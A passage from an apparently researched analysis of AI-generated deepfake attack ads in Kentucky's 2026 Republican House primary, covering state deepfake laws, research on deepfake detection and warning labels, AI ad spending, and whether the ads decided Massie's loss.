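Bartel's lawyers had argued that the law was vague, discriminated by viewpoint and forced people to print a disclaimer written by the government. Their point about viewpoint is hard to answer. Montana required a label on a deepfake meant to make a candidate look bad, but required one on a flattering deepfake only if it was meant to deceive voters. Mendez had found much the same fault in California's law. Kentucky's rule doesn't have this fault, because candidates can sue over any realistic fake made without their consent, including a flattering one. But that may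 not be enough, since Park faulted Hawaii's law for discriminating by content and speaker.

### Complaints in the 2026 elections

The Texas law bans AI ads meant to influence an election if they run in the 30 days before it. In September 2026, Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor, filed a criminal complaint under the law against the Republican incumbent, Dan Patrick. His campaign had run AI ads showing her at a football game in a shirt that read "taxes" instead of "Texas." Goodwin argued that the 30 days should count back from the start of early voting, Walker reported. Patrick's campaign removed the ads and called the video "obvious parody." Prosecutors are not known to have charged anyone. According to a September report linked in Walker's article, a dispute in the East Valley, outside Phoenix, could test Arizona's law.

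Michigan's label rule caused less trouble. It had led to just one campaign finance complaint by mid-July, according to *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan's new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026). Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, ran an ad that showed him driving a tractor toward Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who had fallen to the ground. The ad ended with an AI version of Dana Nessel, the state's Democratic attorney general, reciting the legal notice that the video was fake, which made the disclaimer part of the joke. A single ad can't refute Mendez's view of labels, but it shows that a sponsor can comply with a label rule and still run a harsh, mocking ad.

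Candidates in states without a suitable law have sent cease-and-desist letters instead. Jessica Bichler sent one in August over a state senator's AI ads in North Carolina, which has no ban on AI in campaign ads.

### For and against regulation

Supporters of regulation can argue that a deepfake is different from the lies in *Driehaus*. Whether the Affordable Care Act paid for abortions depends on how someone reads a complicated law, and an election commission shouldn't settle that. But a judge can decide whether Massie checked into a hotel with two congresswomen, and whether footage of it is real, without deciding who is right about politics. The law also wouldn't punish people who order deepfakes for honest mistakes, because they know the footage is fake.

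A label also informs voters without removing the ad. The Supreme Court has accepted that principle for other election disclosures. In *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which freed corporations to spend on elections, eight of the nine justices upheld federal rules requiring ads to identify their sponsors. Such rules need only a substantial connection to an important public interest. Mendez thought that precedent didn't fit humorists who post videos online. It fits a super PAC with a multimillion-dollar television budget much better, and none of the rulings on deepfake laws concerned a television ad.

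Opponents' best evidence comes from Montana. Legislators there used a deception law against mailers that criticized their votes, and Bartel faced the complaints for months before the regulator agreed he had done nothing wrong. Even a modest rule can scare off critics who can't afford a lawyer. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomed the Hawaii decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

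Opponents can also argue, as Mendez did, that defamation law already covers the worst fakes, but this is less convincing when a primary is fifteen days away. On balance, the objections are strong against bans and criminal penalties but much weaker against a short label on an expensive television ad.

### What Kentucky could safely change

Replacing the outdated reference to generative adversarial networks would carry little risk. The legislature could use the definition of generative AI from elsewhere in the same act and state that the rule covers invented scenes as well as altered recordings. Clearer wording would also help defend the law against a claim that it is vague.

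Covering super PACs would probably make the law easier to defend. Judges distrust a speech law that fails to address much of the harm it targets, as a deepfake rule does when it exempts the biggest outside spenders.

The legislature could also set the label's size by borrowing the federal standard for the sponsor's written statement in television ads (four seconds, 4% of the picture's height), which would be far less intrusive than the labels in California and Hawaii. A deadline for judges to rule would address the timing problem that Cole found in Ohio's law.

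Extending the law to federal races would be harder. It would not create much of a First Amendment problem, but federal campaign law might displace the rule. To get the easier First Amendment test from *Citizens United*, the state would compare its label to a campaign finance disclosure, but federal law displaces that kind of state rule in races for Congress. An amendment could therefore be effective in a race for governor but have no effect in the next race for Massie's old seat.

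Congress or the president could also try to block state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not repeal a state law by itself.

Letting judges order ads off the air before a trial would be the riskiest change, because that is a prior restraint. Criminal penalties, forfeiture of office and letting anyone sue would also make a court challenge more likely. So would limiting the rule to ads meant to injure a candidate, as Montana did.

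The hardest choice is whether to impose a small civil fine for leaving off the label. Without a fine, super PACs have little reason to add a label before a judge orders it, but a fine would make Kentucky's law more like Montana's. The state would have the best chance of defending a fine that applied only to paid ads by candidates and political committees, covered both flattering and hostile deepfakes, and took effect only after a judge had found a violation.

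## Would voters have taken the scenes for real, and does a label help?

Some voters probably did take the hotel scene in the throuple ad for real, because people of all ages are bad at spotting good deepfakes. Older viewers may be somewhat easier to fool, but the evidence for that is weaker than Massie suggested. In experiments, a clear warning shown before a deepfake reduces its influence but doesn't remove it. MAGA KY's line of small type was far less prominent than those warnings, and the foxhole ad had no apparent label. No published study seems to have tested either ad on viewers, so this evidence comes from other material.

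### Are older people easier to fool?

Massie predicted that older voters would believe the throuple ad. The day before the primary, The Washington Times asked Natalie Ebner and Didem Pehlivanoglu, who study aging and deception at the University of Florida, about his prediction, and they largely agreed. They argued that deepfakes often look smoother than real footage, which makes them easier for an aging brain to process, and that people mistake this ease for authenticity. People also tend to assume that what they see is real, a "truth bias" that Ebner and Pehlivanoglu said grows with age and repetition. That is a concern with television ads, which campaigns pay to repeat.

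A 2026 study of brain activity, *When fakes feel real*, supports part of this. Both younger and older participants judged deepfake images to be more real than genuine ones, and the older group did so more strongly. The anterior insula, a brain region, was less active when participants looked at the fakes, but that link did not differ between the age groups, so it doesn't explain why the older participants did worse. The study used still images, which have no narrator or plot to reveal that they are fake.

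*Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, a 2023 study of video, also found that older adults did worse. In its sample of adults, the chance of correctly identifying a deepfake fell by about half a percentage point with each year of age, or 16 to 24 points over a 40-year age gap. Its results on political leaning are a poor guide to Kentucky's Republican primary voters, because conservatives did about 15 points worse than liberals in the adult sample but better than liberals among the teachers it surveyed.

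That study is now mainly of historical interest because video generators have improved so much since 2023. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026) found that fakes made with diffusion models are harder to detect than those made with older GANs. It also found that people with little experience of generative AI more often mistook fake videos for real ones, and that people with a lot of experience made the fewest errors.

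That suggests a better version of Massie's claim. Age may matter partly because older people have used AI less. If so, a 70-year-old who makes AI pictures for fun could be harder to fool than a 40-year-old who never has. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested this idea with faces made by ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. Participants judged one portrait at a time and reported how often they encountered AI. The paper calls detection "a moving target" because generators improve while viewers learn new cues.

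Younger and more confident viewers may be fooled too. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 22 of 24 participants knew the word "deepfake" and most felt confident about spotting one. The researchers recorded their answers, eye movements and brain waves, and none of these reliably distinguished the fake videos from the real ones. The sample is tiny, but earlier studies also found overconfidence. The researchers suggest that people may also be quicker to accept footage of a face they recognize, which would make a fake of a well-known congressman like Massie more likely to be believed.

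Lab tests could overstate or understate how well people spot fakes on television. Participants in a detection test know that some of the clips may be fake, and they are paying attention. Someone half-watching the news isn't expecting a fake, so more viewers may miss one at home. But a lab clip often gives people only the picture to judge by, while viewers of the Kentucky ads also had the narration and whatever they already knew about the candidates.

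### Partisanship and the older voter

Guilherme Ramos, a marketing professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, offers a different explanation of why older people spread more false political stories. In *The age of misinformation*, Ramos and Van Boven (2026) tested whether older adults are worse at telling true from false or more partisan. They surveyed 1,716 people in the United States and 697 in Brazil around the two countries' 2022 elections. Participants read political headlines, some of which fact-checkers had found false, and said how likely they were to share each one. In a follow-up, they also judged whether the headlines were true.

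The researchers analyzed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures how well a person distinguishes true items from false ones separately from how readily the person accepts items as true. An ordinary accuracy score combines the two. Someone who believes every headline that flatters Republicans, true or false, has a strong bias but may be no worse than average at telling true headlines from false ones.

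CU Boulder's *Older adults share more political misinformation. Here's why* (2025) reports that age predicted partisan bias in what people believed and what they were willing to share. The effect appeared in both countries studied and across parties. It held after the researchers accounted for income and education, and differences in analytical thinking did not explain it. Age did not reliably predict how well people told true headlines from false ones.

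Ben Lyons of the University of Utah reached a similar conclusion from survey experiments with about 10,000 people and internet records from about 4,500. The Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026) reported that adults over 60 were about as skeptical of false headlines as younger people, yet read and shared more misinformation. Older people knew less about how the internet works but more about how journalists produce news. Lyons blames what he calls congeniality bias, the habit of seeking out and believing whatever fits one's existing views. He also noted that only a small share of people of any age spread misinformation.

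In 2016, Facebook users over 65 shared almost seven times as many fake news stories as users under 30. But fewer than 9% of Americans shared any such links, and that was before anyone could use a laptop to make a convincing video of a congressman. A 2023 Pew survey cited by The Washington Times found that nearly six in ten Americans weren't sure what a deepfake was. That share has probably fallen now that so many people use AI.

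Ramos and Lyons mostly used written headlines, and Ramos accepts that video may be different. Asked about the throuple ad, he told The Washington Times that AI makes false stories "more vivid and emotionally 'sticky,'" and therefore more likely to spread among people whose views they fit. His study did not measure this, so it is an informed guess.

This research is also hard to apply to Kentucky because it compares how people treat stories that favor their own party with stories that favor the other one, and everyone voting in this primary was a registered Republican. The closest equivalent is the split between voters who put loyalty to Trump first and those who liked Massie's independence. If partisan bias works the same way inside a party, the throuple ad would have seemed most believable to people who already thought Massie had joined the left, few of whom would have been planning to vote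 for him. Massie's worry about older voters matters more for undecided ones, but none of these studies looked at undecided voters in a primary.

Older voters were still a sensible group for Massie to worry about, because there are so many of them. More than half the voters in every US election are over 50, according to a blogger's notes on a conference talk by Lyons (Snurb, 2026, *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information*). Even if older people are no easier to fool than younger people, most of the people an ad fools in an ordinary election will be over 50.

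### What a warning does

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports the most relevant experiments on labels. They tested whether a deepfake still influences people who have been told it is fake.

For the first two experiments, they made a one-minute video of an invented local official, "John Carter," who appears to admit taking a bribe while someone secretly films him in a bar. The hidden-camera style makes it a decent match for the throuple ad. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video," followed by a short explanation of the term. Others read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist, or nothing. A control group watched a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession. The third experiment used a video in which a vegan influencer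 confesses to eating meat.

The table shows the share of participants who judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, general warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Confession drowned out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 people): bribe | Not tested | Not tested | 53% | 12% |
| 2 (275 people): bribe | 86% | 63% | 47% | 10% |
| 3 (223 people): eating meat | 88% | Not tested | 56% | Not tested |

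The specific warning helped a lot, but about half of the people who saw the warning still relied on the confession. Participants in the second experiment rated Carter's guilt on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.14 without a warning, 0.62 with the specific warning and −0.29 when noise covered the confession. By that measure, the specific warning removed a little over 60% of the video's effect.

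Some participants presumably ignored the warning or didn't believe it, but the result held among those who said afterward that they knew the video was fake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 participants still used the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. Participants who had read the warning also thought him less suitable for public office than the control group did, which is close to the effect an attack ad is meant to have.

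Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) found much the same thing with far more people in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 participants in Britain, who read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. Warning participants that the video was probably fake and its content probably false lowered their belief in the politician's guilt, but not to the level of people who never saw the video. In the second experiment, some participants were also told that the witness had fraud convictions. Together with the warning, this cut the video's effect by only about half. Clark and Lewandowsky are also among this paper's five authors, so it is not a fully independent check.

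Warnings can also make people doubt real videos. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the specific warning in front of a genuine video of the confession, the share who found Carter guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66%. A politician caught on a real recording could benefit from the same doubt by calling the recording a deepfake.

### How a fake that viewers recognize can still do damage

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information keeps affecting people's judgments after they learn that it is false. One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. For example, if the witness who identified a driver turns out to be fake, people no longer know who was driving. Without another suspect, they tend to go back to the original one.

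That explanation fits a hit-and-run better than it fits the throuple ad. The ad's hotel scene with Ocasio-Cortez did not explain an event that voters were already wondering about, so a viewer who learned that the scene was fake did not need another explanation to replace it.

The two Kentucky ads seem more likely to have influenced viewers in a simpler way, by letting them reject the scene but keep the accusation behind it. The hotel scene is false, but that doesn't settle whether Massie sided with the left against Trump, and the ad gave viewers a memorable picture of that claim. The battlefield clip depends entirely on this effect. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan Media Project, made a similar point about AI ads in general, telling Fortune that voters who recognize an ad as AI may still absorb the misinformation in it (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million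 on AI-made ads*).

There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is as strong outside the lab. First, Spearing and colleagues note that corrections often completely erase the effect of false information on people's impressions of a person. They suspect their result differed because it concerned a specific crime rather than someone's general character. Attack ads are mostly about character, so an effective correction might undo more of the damage than these experiments suggest.

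Participants also knew only what the researchers told them about John Carter, so they had little besides the fake confession to judge his guilt by. Clark and Lewandowsky admit that a fictional man in a fictional deepfake may have confused some people, who may have answered as if they were judging a character in a film. Kentucky voters had known Massie as their congressman since 2012. Spearing and colleagues suggest that warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what people already know about a famous person, and Massie's supposed romance with two left-wing Democrats contradicts much of what voters knew about him.

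None of these experiments tested delay or repetition. Participants answered questions within minutes of watching, in surveys that took six to eight minutes. A voter who saw the throuple ad in early May had up to two weeks to forget it or to hear Massie denounce it, but might also have seen it twenty more times.

The evidence supports modest concern. Knowing that a scene is fake only partly protects people from its influence, but the lab results probably exaggerate how much such a scene would hurt a politician voters already know.

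### Would viewers notice a small label?

Participants in these studies could hardly miss the warning, which appeared by itself before the video. Spearing and colleagues kept it on the screen for at least five seconds. They caution that real warnings are often subtle and may go unnoticed, so their results probably show labels at their most effective. MAGA KY put its label at the bottom of the screen while the video played and a narrator spoke. Many viewers probably never read it, but no published experiment seems to have measured how many people read small AI labels in television ads.

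The experimental warnings also told people outright that the video was a deepfake and explained what that meant, which MAGA KY's vaguer label did not. Clark and Lewandowsky describe a 2025 experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues that tested labels on AI-generated posts. The labels made people believe the content less but barely changed how willing they were to engage with it. If that holds for political ads, a label could persuade someone that the throuple ad was fake without stopping them from sending it to friends.

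In the foxhole ad, a label would mainly have helped with the rally clip, which is easier to believe than the battle.

Labeling only some ads may also mislead people about the rest. Spearing and colleagues cite research on an "implied truth effect," in which people who see warnings on some false items assume that the unmarked ones are accurate. A Kentucky viewer who noticed the label on MAGA KY's ad could have assumed that the rally footage in Kentucky 4th PAC's ad was real because that ad had no label. But other studies find that warnings make people distrust everything, including true material.

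### Does a label hurt the sponsor?

Super PACs have reason to worry that labeling a deepfake ad might hurt them. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports an October poll by the AAPC Foundation, which is linked to the political consultants' trade association. In that poll, 95% of likely voters said it was unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said. A label on such an ad tells voters that the sponsor has done this.

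But people often condemn attack ads in polls and respond to them anyway. The question was also about invented speech, while the Kentucky ads reportedly show invented actions. To find out whether labels hurt sponsors, researchers would have to show viewers the same ad with and without a label and ask them about its sponsor. No such experiment on deepfake attack ads seems to have been published.

Some sponsors clearly don't expect a label to ruin an ad. In Michigan's Senate race, the super PAC Front Line Action put both a written and a spoken AI label on its deepfake of the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed, according to *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026). In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity, the Republican candidate for governor, had an AI version of Governor Josh Shapiro announce that AI had made the ad "thanks to big, beautiful data centers," and then attacked Shapiro's record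 on data centers.

### How many AI ads ran in 2026?

Kentucky's two deepfakes came early in a rapid increase in AI political ads. The Wesleyan Media Project found less than $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the whole 2024 election cycle. Its 2026 counts and a later total from the trade publication Nieman Lab are below.

| Published | AI ads | Spending on them | Ads with an AI label | Republican share of ads | Democratic share of ads |
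|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | 70% | 18% |
| September 4 | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | 80% | 11% |
| Mid-October (ads to October 11) | 220 | $137 million | 27% | 81% | 12% |
| November 12 (Nieman Lab) | Not given | $187 million | Not given | 90% | Not given |

The first two rows come from the project's own releases, and the third comes from Greenwood. Each party's column includes both its candidates and groups that favor the party. The remaining ads came from independents or from groups without a clear party leaning.

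Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, credits the last total to reporting by Poynter, a journalism institute, but doesn't explain the calculation. The 90% figure looks odd because raising the Republican share of ads from 81% to 90% in a month would have taken about 200 new AI ads, all of them Republican. Republicans accounted for 88% of the spending in October, so the November figure may be a share of spending rather than of ads.

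These are counts of AI ads, and a deepfake is only one kind. An ad that uses an AI-generated handshake instead of stock footage also counts, and Massie's ad would count for its elephant if the project spotted it. The totals therefore don't show how much sponsors spent on fake scenes of their opponents.

The Wesleyan Media Project counts an ad as using AI if it carries an AI label, if journalists or the tracking firm AdImpact report that it used AI, or if the project's own staff flag it and the team confirms it. AdImpact then estimates how much the sponsor spent on airing it. The project calls the result an undercount because no federal rule requires a label and skillful use of AI in the background of a shot can go unnoticed. Both Kentucky ads would have qualified because reporters described them as deepfakes.

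This method also affects the label figures. In May the staff had just begun checking ads themselves, so the list relied on news reports and on searches for labels, which favor labeled ads. By September, staff were also confirming AI visuals in ads without labels. Part of the fall from 48% to 31% may therefore reflect better searching rather than less honest sponsors. Almost all the ads that the project still misses are unlabeled, because a label would have made them easy to find, so the true share of AI ads with a label is probably lower than any figure in the table.

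Sponsors also tended to leave labels off the ads they spent most on. In September, 69% of the ads had no label, and those ads accounted for 78% of the money, according to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026). MAGA KY was therefore in the minority when it labeled the throuple ad, especially among groups with large budgets. Kentucky 4th PAC, like most sponsors, used no label.

### Why most of the ads were Republican

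Ridout attributes the imbalance to Republicans' warmer attitude toward AI. Trump has strongly supported building AI data centers, and Ridout thinks Republican voters are therefore more likely to be neutral or favorable toward an AI ad. Greenwood cites a survey of political consultants in which more Republicans than Democrats used AI every day.

The Kentucky ads only partly fit this pattern. Both sponsors supported Republicans, so the ads would count as Republican, but their targets were Republicans too. A large Republican share of AI ads doesn't mean that Democrats were always the targets, particularly in the spring, when many of the most expensive contests were Republican primaries.

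### AI ads in other races

The ad most similar to the throuple ad comes from the Republican Senate primary in Texas. Attorney General Ken Paxton attacked Senator John Cornyn with an AI video of Cornyn dancing with Jasmine Crockett, a Democratic congresswoman whom many Republican voters dislike, according to The Washington Times. Like MAGA KY, Paxton portrayed a Republican's supposed disloyalty as intimacy with a woman from the other party. Cornyn's team responded with an ad in which Paxton parties with alleged mistresses at a "Love Shack."

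Other sponsors chose scenes that were harder to mistake for news. Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, showed the Texas Democrat James Talarico in a dress, singing new words to a tune from *The Sound of Music*. The online ad drew millions of views, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026). Talarico looks lifelike in it, but few people would think he really recorded the song. In that respect it resembles the battlefield clip of Gallrein.

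Front Line Action's Michigan ad is closer to the hotel scene. It includes a fabricated family photograph of El-Sayed with the left-wing podcaster Hasan Piker and four women in face veils. Solender reported that the group defended the ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements." MAGA KY could have defended its ad similarly by citing Massie's votes. Both groups had some basis for their political accusations, but they had no basis for the scenes they showed.

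In Georgia, the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, ran deepfakes with no AI label that showed Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The deepfakes mocked his campaign's reported spending on hair and makeup. Such a fake may be especially hard to catch because it shows something ordinary, and a viewer who has heard about the spending has little reason to question it.

In the fall, No Going Back PAC ran several AI ads in Kentucky's neighboring 6th district to help the Republican Ralph Alvarado, including one with multiple deepfakes of his Democratic opponent, Zach Dembo. MAGA Inc., which had helped fund MAGA KY, also backed the group. Dembo said he had expected his opponents to lie about his record, "but I did not expect them to lie about my appearance."

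## Did the ads decide the result?

The throuple ad very probably did not decide the primary by itself. Massie lost by 10,283 votes, so the ad would have had to switch about 5% of all voters from Massie to Gallrein. Experiments usually find that watching a political ad changes the votes of about 1% of viewers or fewer. The combined advertising against Massie is a more plausible cause, but Massie's side also advertised heavily, and Trump was also campaigning against him.

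### The count and the turnout

Gallrein beat Massie by 57,822 votes to 47,539 (54.9% to 45.1%), according to the Kentucky Secretary of State's *Official 2026 Primary Election Results* (2026). He carried 19 of the district's 21 counties. Massie won Mason County by 33 votes and also carried Lewis County, his home base, though by a much smaller margin than in 2022, according to PBS NewsHour's *Trump-backed Gallrein defeats Rep. Thomas Massie in GOP primary* (2026).

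That report attributes Gallrein's win to four suburban counties (Boone, Kenton and Campbell near Cincinnati, and Oldham near Louisville). Voters there cast 61% of the votes, but Gallrein led by less than 7 points in those counties, compared with more than 14 in the other 17 combined. In November he won the seat with 137,623 votes, or 54%, according to the unofficial count in the Kentucky Secretary of State's *2026 General Election Election* (2026).

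Turnout was high for a primary, but not extraordinary. WKMS's *Hot-ticket federal races fuel rise in Kentucky primary voter turnout* (2026) reported that 33.9% of the district's registered Republicans voted, compared with more than 31% in 2020 and more than 27% in 2014. The increase over 2022 seems to have been larger. Boone County's clerk, Justin Crigler, told LINK nky (2026) that turnout there, counting all parties, was almost double the 2022 level.

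Some of Massie's supporters took the high turnout as a sign of fraud. Massie wrote online that he did not believe fraud had cost him the race and that he would not ask for a recount.

### What the polls can show

Republican-aligned firms conducted all the published polls of the two candidates. The table leaves out two of Big Data Poll's overlapping surveys from the final week, which showed the candidates within two points of each other.

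| Dates (2026) | Pollster | Massie | Gallrein | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 3–7 | Big Data Poll | 52% | 48% | Not shown |
| April 6–7 | Quantus Insights | 47% | 38% | 14% |
| May 11–12 | Quantus Insights | 43% | 48% | 8% |
| May 12–14 | Big Data Poll | 51% | 49% | Not shown |
| May 12–15 | Neighborhood Research and Media | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| May 15–16 | SoCal Strategies | 42% | 49% | 9% |
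| May 16–17 | Grayhouse | 44% | 51% | 5% |
| May 16–18 | Big Data Poll | 50% | 50% | Not shown |

These polls cannot isolate the effect of either ad. The foxhole ad probably began in the first days of April, just as the earliest polls were under way, so no poll predates it. The throuple ad came out around May 4, in the middle of a five-week gap in polling. Anything else that happened in those five weeks could also explain a change.

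The two firms that polled in both months also disagree about how much changed. Quantus's polls show a swing of about 14 points toward Gallrein when voters' first answers are compared, with a margin of error of roughly 11. LINK nky (2026) reported a swing of nearly 17 points in the same polls, but it compared an April figure that left out undecided voters' leanings with a May figure that included them. Big Data Poll found a swing of two points by mid-May and four by the eve of the vote. Quantus came closer to the result, so its swing deserves more weight.

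Even in the Quantus polls, Massie lost only four points, while Gallrein gained ten and the undecided share shrank. Undecided voters in May leaned toward Gallrein by more than two to one. The simplest explanation is that many voters who were undecided in April settled on Trump's candidate, although the polls can't track individuals because each one surveyed different people.

Gamblers did not treat the throuple ad as a turning point either. On the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi, Massie's chance of winning stayed between 70% and 79% for much of April and early May. Gallrein briefly became the favorite on May 13, when the Quantus poll came out, but Massie regained the lead the next day.

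### Massie's own explanation

On the Sunday after his defeat, Massie said on *Meet the Press* that the AI videos had been "very effective on the boomers," TheWrap reported. He said he had won younger generations "overwhelmingly." He also said his opponents had spent $20 million to $25 million against him and "expanded the pool of voters" to include many uninformed people.

He was right that age divided the voters. The New Neo's blog post *The Massie/Gallrein race and the youth vote* reproduces the age breakdown from the May Quantus poll.

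| Age | Leader | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 17–25 | Massie | 25 |
| 26–35 | Massie | 56 |
| 36–45 | Massie | 38 |
| 46–55 | Massie | 17 |
| 56–65 | Gallrein | 18 |
| 66–75 | Gallrein | 35 |
| 76 and over | Gallrein | 33 |

If this poll is right, Massie did win younger Republicans easily. He also claimed to have won Generation X, then about 46 to 61 years old, but that group looks closely divided in the poll. After the vote, the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Ed Gallrein Has Boomers To Thank For Defeating Thomas Massie* used the same poll to describe how each age group had voted. The New Neo pointed out that it was not an exit poll, and no exit poll of this primary is known.

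Massie's problem was that few young Republicans voted. People under 35 made up 11% of the district's Republican turnout, while those aged 62 and over made up 46%, according to the Kentucky State Board of Elections' *Voter Turnout by Age and Sex* (2026).

But Gallrein was already well ahead among older voters before the throuple ad appeared. In early April, Big Data Poll found that 65% of voters over 65 supported him, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In mid-May, after the ad, it found 61%. Both figures come from small subgroups in small polls, so the drop may be noise, but an ad that was "very effective on the boomers" should have raised his support. The ad may have kept some older voters from returning to Massie, but the age gap needs another explanation, such as greater loyalty to Trump.

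Massie's claim that younger people "don't get fooled by artificial intelligence" is also overstated, since experiments have found that people of all ages struggle to spot well-made deepfakes.

### Did new voters defeat him?

If 31% of registered Republicans had voted in the House race, as in 2020, there would have been about 8,900 fewer voters. Gallrein won by more than that, so Massie would still have lost without those voters, even if all of them had chosen Gallrein. If turnout had been 27%, as in 2014, there would have been about 21,400 fewer voters, and Gallrein would have needed about 74% of their votes for the higher turnout to explain his win.

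The 2022 primary may be the fairest comparison, because it was also a midterm and more recent. If Republican turnout across the district had doubled since then, as overall turnout nearly did in Boone County, Gallrein would have needed only about 60% of the new voters. Massie's theory is therefore possible, but it depends heavily on which earlier primary is used for comparison. It also depends on how the new voters split, which no published poll measured.

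Even if new voters made the difference, ads weren't the only reason to turn out. WKMS reported that Massie, in the online post about fraud, listed the contested US Senate primary and heated local elections along with the record ad spending. Republican turnout was higher in Kentucky's 5th district (35.9%) than in the 4th (34.4%), even though the 5th's congressman, Hal Rogers, won his primary with 77% of the vote.

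The House race clearly interested people who came to the polls. Comparing the state's turnout figures with its vote counts shows that fewer than 2% of Republican voters in the 4th district cast no valid vote in that race, against 7% in the 5th. Older Republicans also turned out at a higher rate in the 4th than in any of the state's other five districts: 52.6% of those aged 62 and over voted, compared with 47.1% statewide. At the statewide rate, about 5,100 fewer of them would have voted. If these extra voters favored Gallrein by the leads that the May polls gave him among the oldest voters, they added roughly 1,100 to 1,800 votes to his winning margin of 10,283.

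There is little evidence that the new voters were uninformed. Massie gave the example of a man his daughter overheard at a polling place, looking for Gallrein's name on a ballot that didn't list him. But she lives outside the district, so the man could not have voted against Massie. WKMS also found a Democrat in Louisville who had hoped to vote for Massie but learned she couldn't.

Massie's spending figure was probably too high. Groups and campaigns reported spending about $18 million for Gallrein, including on positive ads.

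### How many votes the throuple ad had to move

Gallrein won by 9.76% of the 105,361 votes. Each voter who switched from Gallrein to Massie would have reduced that margin by two votes, so reversing the result would have taken slightly more than half the margin. If 5,142 of Gallrein's voters, or about 4.88% of all voters, had chosen Massie instead, Massie would have won by one vote.

If an ad reached a share *r* of voters and switched a share *p* of those, it decided the race only if *r* × *p* was at least *m*/2. The table shows the required *p* for several values of *r*. Only viewers who would otherwise have voted for Massie could switch away from him, and the last column assumes they were half of all viewers.

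| Voters who saw the ad (*r*) | Viewers it had to switch (*p*) | Would-be Massie voters it had to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| 75% | 6.5% | 13% |
| 50% | 9.8% | 20% |
| 25% | 19.5% | 39% |

These are net figures. If the ad disgusted some of Gallrein's supporters into voting for Massie, as Massie predicted it might, it would have had to win over even more of Massie's supporters to decide the result.

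Ads can also change who votes. A new Gallrein voter, or a Massie voter who stays home, changes the margin by only one vote, so an ad that worked through turnout alone would have had to affect 10,284 people. A combination of the two effects, such as 2,500 switched voters and 5,284 new Gallrein voters, would also have been enough.

### What research on political ads has found

The best randomized evidence suggests a single ad has a much smaller effect than that. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck ran 59 experiments on about 34,000 people, which they reported in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020). They showed some people a real campaign ad and others an unrelated commercial, then asked how they would vote. The average ad moved vote choice by less than one percentage point. Attack ads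 did not work much better than positive ones, and the effects were similar in primaries and the general election.

If the throuple ad reached three-quarters of the primary's voters and switched 1% of them from Massie to Gallrein, it changed about 790 votes and widened the margin by about 1,580. Without the ad, Massie would still have lost by about 8,700 votes. If the ad switched 3%, he would have lost by about 5,500 without it.

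People in those experiments saw an ad once, though, while a television campaign repeats it for days. Gerber, Gimpel, Green and Shaw tested a real campaign in *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (2011). Governor Rick Perry of Texas let them randomize where and when his 2006 reelection campaign would start its television ads. Heavy advertising strongly affected voters' preferences, but most of that effect disappeared within about a week. MAGA KY advertised up to the primary, so even a short-lived effect could still have influenced votes. But Perry's ads briefly faced little competing advertising on television, while in Kentucky the other side was advertising heavily too.

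Studies of election results also find that television advertising matters. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) examined general elections from 2000 to 2018 and found larger effects in races for lower offices than in presidential ones. The ads worked mainly by persuading people rather than by increasing turnout among a party's supporters. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighboring counties that received different amounts of presidential advertising because they were in different television markets. Ads shifted vote shares but had almost no effect on total turnout. This is some evidence against Massie's idea of an expanded electorate, although a House primary has far more nonvoters who could be mobilized than a presidential election does.

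Most of this research covers general elections, where a party label tells most voters whom to support. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments, most of them on mail, phone calls and canvassers' visits. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero, but they found that campaigns could persuade voters in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels to decide.

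Both candidates were Republicans, so ads could influence voters more than in a general election. But Trump's endorsement gave voters a cue almost as clear as a party label, and many had known Massie for years, so they had less to learn from an ad than voters in a typical primary. The throuple ad could have been more effective than an average primary ad because it was vivid and got a lot of free publicity. To decide the race, however, it would have needed several times the usual effect, and none of these studies tested a deepfake in a congressional primary.

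### Other reasons Massie lost

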